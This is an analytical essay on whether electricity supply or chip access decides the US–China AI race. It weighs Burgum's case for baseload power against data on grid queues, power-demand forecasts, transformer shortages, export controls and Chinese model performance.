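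### The queue and the case for baseload

Burgum's fifth step, his remedy, is to keep existing baseload plants and build more. The simplest argument for this is that data centers run all night, when solar panels produce no power. He also said that 95 percent of the projects waiting to connect to the grid are intermittent.

The 95 percent figure is accurate, but it includes batteries, which are not intermittent. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which compiles the queues of American grid operators, counted about 2,600 GW waiting at the end of 2023. About 95 percent of that was solar, wind and batteries, and batteries made up about 40 percent of the total. Without them, the intermittent share falls to a little over half. EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026) also reports that a growing share of new solar farms come with their own batteries.

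Developers had completed only about a seventh of the capacity that entered the queue between 2000 and 2018. The list of planned plants that companies report to EIA is a better guide to what they will build. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) analyzes that list for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. At the start of 2025, the list held 51.6 GW of fossil plants and 281.7 GW of clean ones, so fossil fuels made up about 15 percent. By mid-2026, planned gas had grown to a level comparable to planned wind and solar, after adjustment for capacity factors. Companies were moving in the direction Burgum wanted, though they still need turbines for the planned gas plants.

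### Which plants can be ready soonest

Burgum's critics mostly agree that the country needs more power quickly, but they object to how he proposes to get it. Eric Gimon, an adviser at the think tank Energy Innovation, told E&E News that anyone whose priority is "speed to power" should build clean sources, because they are the fastest and cheapest to deploy. Jesse Jenkins, who models energy systems at Princeton, called the administration's moves against clean energy "the single biggest threat" to America's ability to shape AI. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said someone who believes the race is existential should want more oil and gas and "more of everything else". He recommended the policies Burgum had followed as governor.

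John Ketchum, the head of the power company NextEra Energy, warned of shortages if "we take renewables off the table". NextEra is a leading developer of wind and solar, so he had a commercial interest in the warning. But it also runs a large fleet of gas plants, and he knows what it takes to build each kind of plant.

Gas made up only 6.3 GW of the 86 GW that companies planned to add in the United States in 2026, according to EIA. If those gas plants ran at full power all year, they would produce 55 TWh, while the solar farms planned for the same year would produce about 95 TWh at the usual American capacity factor. Gearino (2026), in *So Much Solar*, found that solar was far ahead among the plants that had opened by August, followed by batteries. Lewis (2026), in *EIA*, reported that developers expected to add 82.7 GW of renewables and storage over the next twelve months, while fossil capacity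 would shrink.

Gas cannot catch up quickly because manufacturers have more turbine orders than they can fill. E&E News described a years-long backlog in September 2025, and Taylor and Reolfi still listed turbine supply as an obstacle in October 2026. A turbine ordered now may well arrive after the two years in which Burgum expected gas to matter most.

### The best reply on reliability

The hardest hours for a grid with a lot of solar are winter evenings, when the sun has set and people are heating their homes. In a July 2025 report on grid reliability, the Energy Department argued for keeping plants that can run at such times. It projected that outages could rise from single-digit hours a year to more than 800 hours a year by 2030 if 104 GW of plants closed on schedule. It also projected that only 22 GW of the 209 GW of expected new capacity would be available on demand. The department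 assumed that every announced closure would go ahead and counted only the new projects furthest along, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Owners have since slowed the retirement of coal plants.

Burgum could have made another good argument from China's experience, which is that a country can build solar farms faster than the power lines and storage needed to use them. Qin and Shearer estimate that China's grid failed to absorb 360 TWh of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, about 26 percent of what those plants could have produced. That is more than American solar farms generated in all of 2025. The losses were worst in remote provinces such as Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and small on the coast, where the customers are.

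These points make a strong case for keeping existing plants open, but a much weaker one for building new coal plants or blocking wind and solar. American and Chinese coal plants both ran at about half their capacity in 2025, below the 70 percent that EIA treats as a sign that a plant is running as baseload. Running the American fleet at 70 percent would yield roughly 300 TWh more a year without new plants, although old plants break down more often and many cost more to run than their competitors. Gas plants are also vulnerable to bad weather, and were the largest source of failures in the winter storms of February 2021 and December 2022.

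A grid can also use gas alongside wind and solar. Solar farms save gas at midday for use in the evening, and wind farms save it on windy nights. Someone worried about having enough power on January evenings should therefore want to keep the gas plant and build the wind farm too.

### The halted offshore wind projects

In 2025, however, Burgum's department stopped work on Empire Wind, off New York, for about a month, and then on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80 percent complete. In December it suspended all five large offshore wind projects then under construction, with a combined capacity of nearly 6 GW, citing national security risks. Federal judges let the work resume early in 2026.

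These stoppages are hard to reconcile with an emergency shortage of power, because the region would have had the electricity sooner if the department had not intervened. The developers had already secured money, turbines and a place to connect, which a new gas plant would have to wait for. Offshore wind also blows hardest in winter, when New England runs short of gas because homes need it for heating. However, wind power is intermittent, and 6 GW is small compared with the national total.

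Clean energy has suffered wider damage, but the extent is easy to exaggerate. Climate Power, an advocacy group, counted nearly 14 GW of planned capacity canceled or delayed by August 2025. Taylor and Reolfi found that developers canceled 13.1 GW of clean projects over the whole year, or 4.7 percent of what they had planned, compared with 2.9 percent for fossil projects. Some of those cancellations would have happened under any administration.

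In February 2026, the owners of Vineyard Wind 1, off Massachusetts, and Revolution Wind still planned to bring both fully online that year, adding about 1.5 GW in total. New England's monthly wind output in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about 68 percent more than a year earlier, according to EIA's *Monthly wind generation in ISO-NE is about 68% higher than last year* (2026). The new offshore turbines are the most likely reason.

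## Whether electricity decides who leads in AI

China has much more electricity than the United States but is behind in AI, mainly because it cannot get enough advanced chips. American companies can get the chips, but in some regions they wait years for the power to run them.

### How much power AI will need

A month after Burgum's Senate hearing, the California think tank RAND published *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), a summary of its forecast that AI data centers would need 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The forecasters expected them to need about 21 GW in 2025. They assumed that the supply of AI chips would keep growing exponentially, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

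Power demand has been growing faster than the forecast of 68 GW by the end of 2027 requires. *AI energy use*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, puts the total at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Reaching 68 GW from there would take growth of about 50 percent a year, but Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that data centers' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. The forecast looked extreme in early 2025 but now looks a little low. However, Epoch estimates the 30 GW from chip sales, and some of those chips were probably not yet installed in data centers.

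Forecasts for the United States alone have changed just as quickly. In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. A month later Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) forecast more than 50 GW by 2030, up from 5 GW at the time, according to S&P Global. Epoch estimates the growth in power for the largest training runs by dividing the growth in computing, which has been four- to fivefold a year, by the gains in chip efficiency and the increase in run length. Power per run has grown 2.2-fold a year, and Epoch projects that the largest run in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 GW.

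In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that American AI data centers could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continued, twice the figure from eleven months earlier. The starting point is also uncertain. If the United States had about 70 percent of the 30 GW, it had about 20 GW at the end of 2025, four times EPRI's estimate from August 2025. The estimates probably differ partly because one measures how much power data centers could draw and the other how much they did draw.

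The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a more cautious forecast. It expects data centers of all kinds to use about 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026) in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. The 2030 figure equals an average power draw of 108 GW, a third of the capacity RAND forecast for AI alone.

These forecasts are good evidence that AI will need much more power, and that the increase will be harder for the United States to absorb than for China. Ma, in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that AI's power needs through 2030 will equal only 1 to 5 percent of the power China added in the past five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent for the United States. But forecasts that extrapolate from growth in chip supply cannot show that power will run out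 before chips do, because they assume that every chip will have power. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) points out that utilities overbuild at their customers' expense if they expect too much demand, and risk blackouts if they expect too little.

### Where American companies wait for power

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that power is the main limit. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, developers wait up to seven years for electricity. The paper calls access to advanced chips a secondary concern because the largest technology companies can't get enough power for the chips they already own. This is better evidence than a forecast, since a company with unused chips in storage needs power more than it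 needs another chip.

*Power Is the First AI Policy*, a paper from DRI, a research institute at New York University, found that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned for 2026 had been delayed or canceled. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centers. Transformers, which change electricity to a voltage a site can use, now take four or five years to arrive, up from two or two and a half. China is the largest producer of transformers, so the United States partly depends on its rival to relieve the shortage.

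Much of the trouble is therefore in connecting data centers to the grid, though some regions may also run short of generation. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the Texas grid operator expects a power shortfall in the summer of 2028, and that PJM, the largest American grid, failed in 2025 to buy enough future capacity. The article still calls the debate over gas, nuclear and solar a distraction. If so, Burgum spent much of the year on the wrong problem, since he talked far more about baseload than about transformers.

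RAND's later paper *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It narrows 66 obstacles to the 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030. Removing them could free up 92 to 297 GW. Faster grid connections account for 65 to 130 GW of that, and faster permits, including better use of federal land, for 16 to 54 GW. Burgum's department can help most with permits, but RAND warns that faster permits will achieve little while the connection queue stays backed up.

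Several technology leaders agree with Burgum about the danger. OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens the American lead, according to Yew and Wen's *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026). Elon Musk calls electricity the key constraint and predicts that China will far exceed everyone else in computing power. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress in 2025 that the United States needed energy "in all forms", including renewables. These leaders know their own construction schedules, but they also want faster permits and cheaper power, and citing a Chinese threat helps them argue for both.

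Total data center requests are a poor measure of the American power shortage because developers often file requests in several places for a single project. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* in the state-run Global Times, cites a widely used figure from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that American grid operators are expected to serve only about 28 percent of more than 1,000 GW of requests. But that share is about 280 GW, nearly three times what Ostrovsky thinks American AI might need in 2030.

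### What companies can pay for

Epoch's December 2025 essay "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. According to Ostrovsky, the basic reason is that energy costs little compared with the hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

A rough calculation for one Chinese data center suggests that electricity is a small part of its cost. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has computing equipment that can draw 170 MW. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running that equipment at full power would cost about $119 million a year, excluding cooling. Spread over five years, the capital cost is $1.28 billion a year. Electricity is then 8 or 9 percent of the combined annual cost, and doubling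 its price would raise the total by less than a tenth.

Companies can afford to overpay for power, and they do. Musk's xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. Google spent $4.8 billion on the power producer Intersect, and Microsoft has said it will pay more for electricity and help pay for the grid's expansion, according to The Information. Data centers could also partly shut down when demand on the grid peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 percent this way would make room for 76 GW, but he adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

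However, a low price does not guarantee quick delivery, and a missing transformer can hold up a billion-dollar building no matter how little the transformer costs. It would take about 700 sites like xAI's to supply 100 GW with turbines, and turbine makers already have years of orders to fill. The turbines would also pollute the air. After xAI installed its turbines, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby Memphis neighborhoods.

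Delays have so far slowed the American buildout but not stopped it. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and companies would be unlikely to keep buying at that rate if they expected most of the chips to sit in warehouses. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025 and was building faster than most other countries. But it called the lead fragile because of the grid, permits and local opposition.

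### China's shortage of chips

China is short of chips rather than electricity. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centers in 2025 and said that people there considered power a "solved problem". Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. The United States has about 17 times as much AI computing power as China per terawatt-hour of electricity generated. The first step of Burgum's argument, that AI turns electricity into intelligence, leaves out the chips needed to do this.

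American export controls keep the best chips, and the equipment to make them, out of China. Huawei is the main domestic alternative. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's output would have the computing power of about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. Huawei's immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

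Better chips also do more computing per gigawatt. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, a gain no country could match by building power plants in the same time. Ma argues that Huawei's less efficient chips offset some of China's advantage in cheap electricity. The programming tools for Chinese chips are another disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes them as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

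Estimates of China's computing power are uncertain and probably too low. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as lower bounds. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be as high as 1.6 million. Epoch's smuggling estimates exclude any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even the highest smuggling estimate would raise China's total to only about 3 million, far less than Nvidia's output in 2026 alone.

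*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers what would happen if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The chips would need roughly 4 GW, including cooling and other equipment, which is less than 1 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025. China could supply that easily, so an American decision about chip exports would change its position in AI far more than another year of building coal plants would.

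### DeepSeek and the need for power

DeepSeek's R1 model unsettled investors in January 2025. Epoch AI has estimated how many calculations it took to train R1 and several American models, and has scored them on its index of overall ability. The score for OpenAI's o1 comes from a separate Epoch AI table.

| Model | Released | Training calculations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
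| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | not known | 143 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |

DeepSeek's R1 clearly beat GPT-4 with about a fifth of the training compute, and matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth. A country with few chips could therefore come close to the best models available then, which weakens the argument that the country with the largest power supply must win.

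DeepSeek's more efficient training did not mean that AI would use less electricity. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers, so each use takes extra computing, which offsets some of the savings from training. Ostrovsky also reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. American companies could copy DeepSeek's methods and use the savings to build larger models, and cheaper AI attracted more customers. By the end of 2025, AI data centers had more power capacity than RAND had forecast before anyone could know how DeepSeek's methods would spread.

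### Chinese models in late 2026

Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch's index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the gap might reach nine months.

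The gap looks much smaller when measured by test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's 6 percent for June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A few percent and eight months can both be right, because scores bunch together when many models do well on the same test. Measuring the gap in months is also inexact. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so the answer depends on which two models one compares, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

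A small average gap can also hide a large one in a skill that matters to governments. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, performed well below the best models on cyberattack tests. This is better support than Burgum's missile example for the second step of his argument, that more capable AI brings military advantage.

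The gap shows that a large power supply is not enough to take the lead. It doesn't show how far China would get with both the power and the chips, because export controls have kept it from having both. If Washington relaxed the controls, or Huawei's chips caught up, China's spare electricity could begin to matter.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also makes the gap hard to interpret. A Chinese developer that distills an American model gains abilities that American chips and electricity helped to create. The gap between the two countries' models may therefore be smaller than it would be if each country built its models alone. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the gap widens as the crackdown takes effect, that would suggest these developers had relied heavily on distillation.

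Three years is also a short time to judge a claim about power plants, which can take longer than that to build. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. One commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking after that, because it may have learned to make advanced chips just as the United States runs into worse power shortages. Burgum's claim is more plausible for the 2030s than for the two years he stressed in July 2025.

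Chinese state media often make arguments similar to Burgum's. Li calls electricity Washington's "shortest stave", after the saying that a barrel holds only as much as its shortest stave allows, and says China's national grid moves cheap power to wherever data centers need it. But Li concedes that the United States has the advantage in advanced chips and leading models. Pochelyntsev's article includes an IEA estimate that Burgum could have cited, that coal supplies about 70 percent of the electricity Chinese data centers use. The agreement proves little, since Beijing has as much reason to advertise China's strength as Burgum has to warn of it. Chinese technology executives were more cautious about China's chances of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

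### Whether one side can win

Burgum never explained what winning would mean, but others have tried. In a May 2026 policy paper quoted by Backer (2026), Anthropic argued that AI will soon be powerful enough to let governments repress their citizens "at unprecedented scale" and to alter the balance of power among nations. The company wrote that democracies have limited time to set the terms because AI is advancing so fast. Anthropic sells AI and benefits from policies that hold back Chinese rivals, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

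The case for a decisive lead is strongest if AI speeds up AI research. A country a few months ahead could then use its best systems to build better ones sooner, and the gap would grow. This would explain why the loser couldn't catch up, which Burgum left unexplained. It is a serious possibility, but there is little evidence for it so far. Chinese models have stayed fairly close behind American ones for three years, even though Chinese developers have far fewer chips.

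Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line, that competitors can and will copy any breakthrough, and that even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. The nuclear comparison may understate the value of a lead, since four years is a long time in AI and atomic bombs did not help anyone design better bombs, as AI might help design better AI. It still counts against Burgum's claim that the leader will "control the world", because the United States did not control the world between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb.

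Another objection is that talk of victory is itself dangerous. In a comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a reader who appears to be the China analyst Paul Triolo criticizes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for holding that democratic AI must win so that it can force regime change in China, a view the reader calls "very very dangerous". If the Chinese government believed that was the goal, it would have a strong reason to race harder. In the milder passage that Backer quotes, the goal is only for democracies to stay ahead.

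Critics also worry that companies in a race will cut back on safety work. On the podcast Limitless, a guest recalled asking OpenAI's Sam Altman why the company's safety and security measures seemed inadequate for where AI might be going. According to the guest, Altman answered that he wished Google wouldn't race so hard. The story is secondhand, but if it is accurate, competition among American companies would create much of the same pressure even if China dropped out.

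Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that it matters a great deal who builds powerful AI first, but denies that this is a reason to neglect safety. It argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they would slow the United States down or help it. A lead of several months would also give American developers time to test their systems before releasing them, but only if they are willing to use some of the lead for this.
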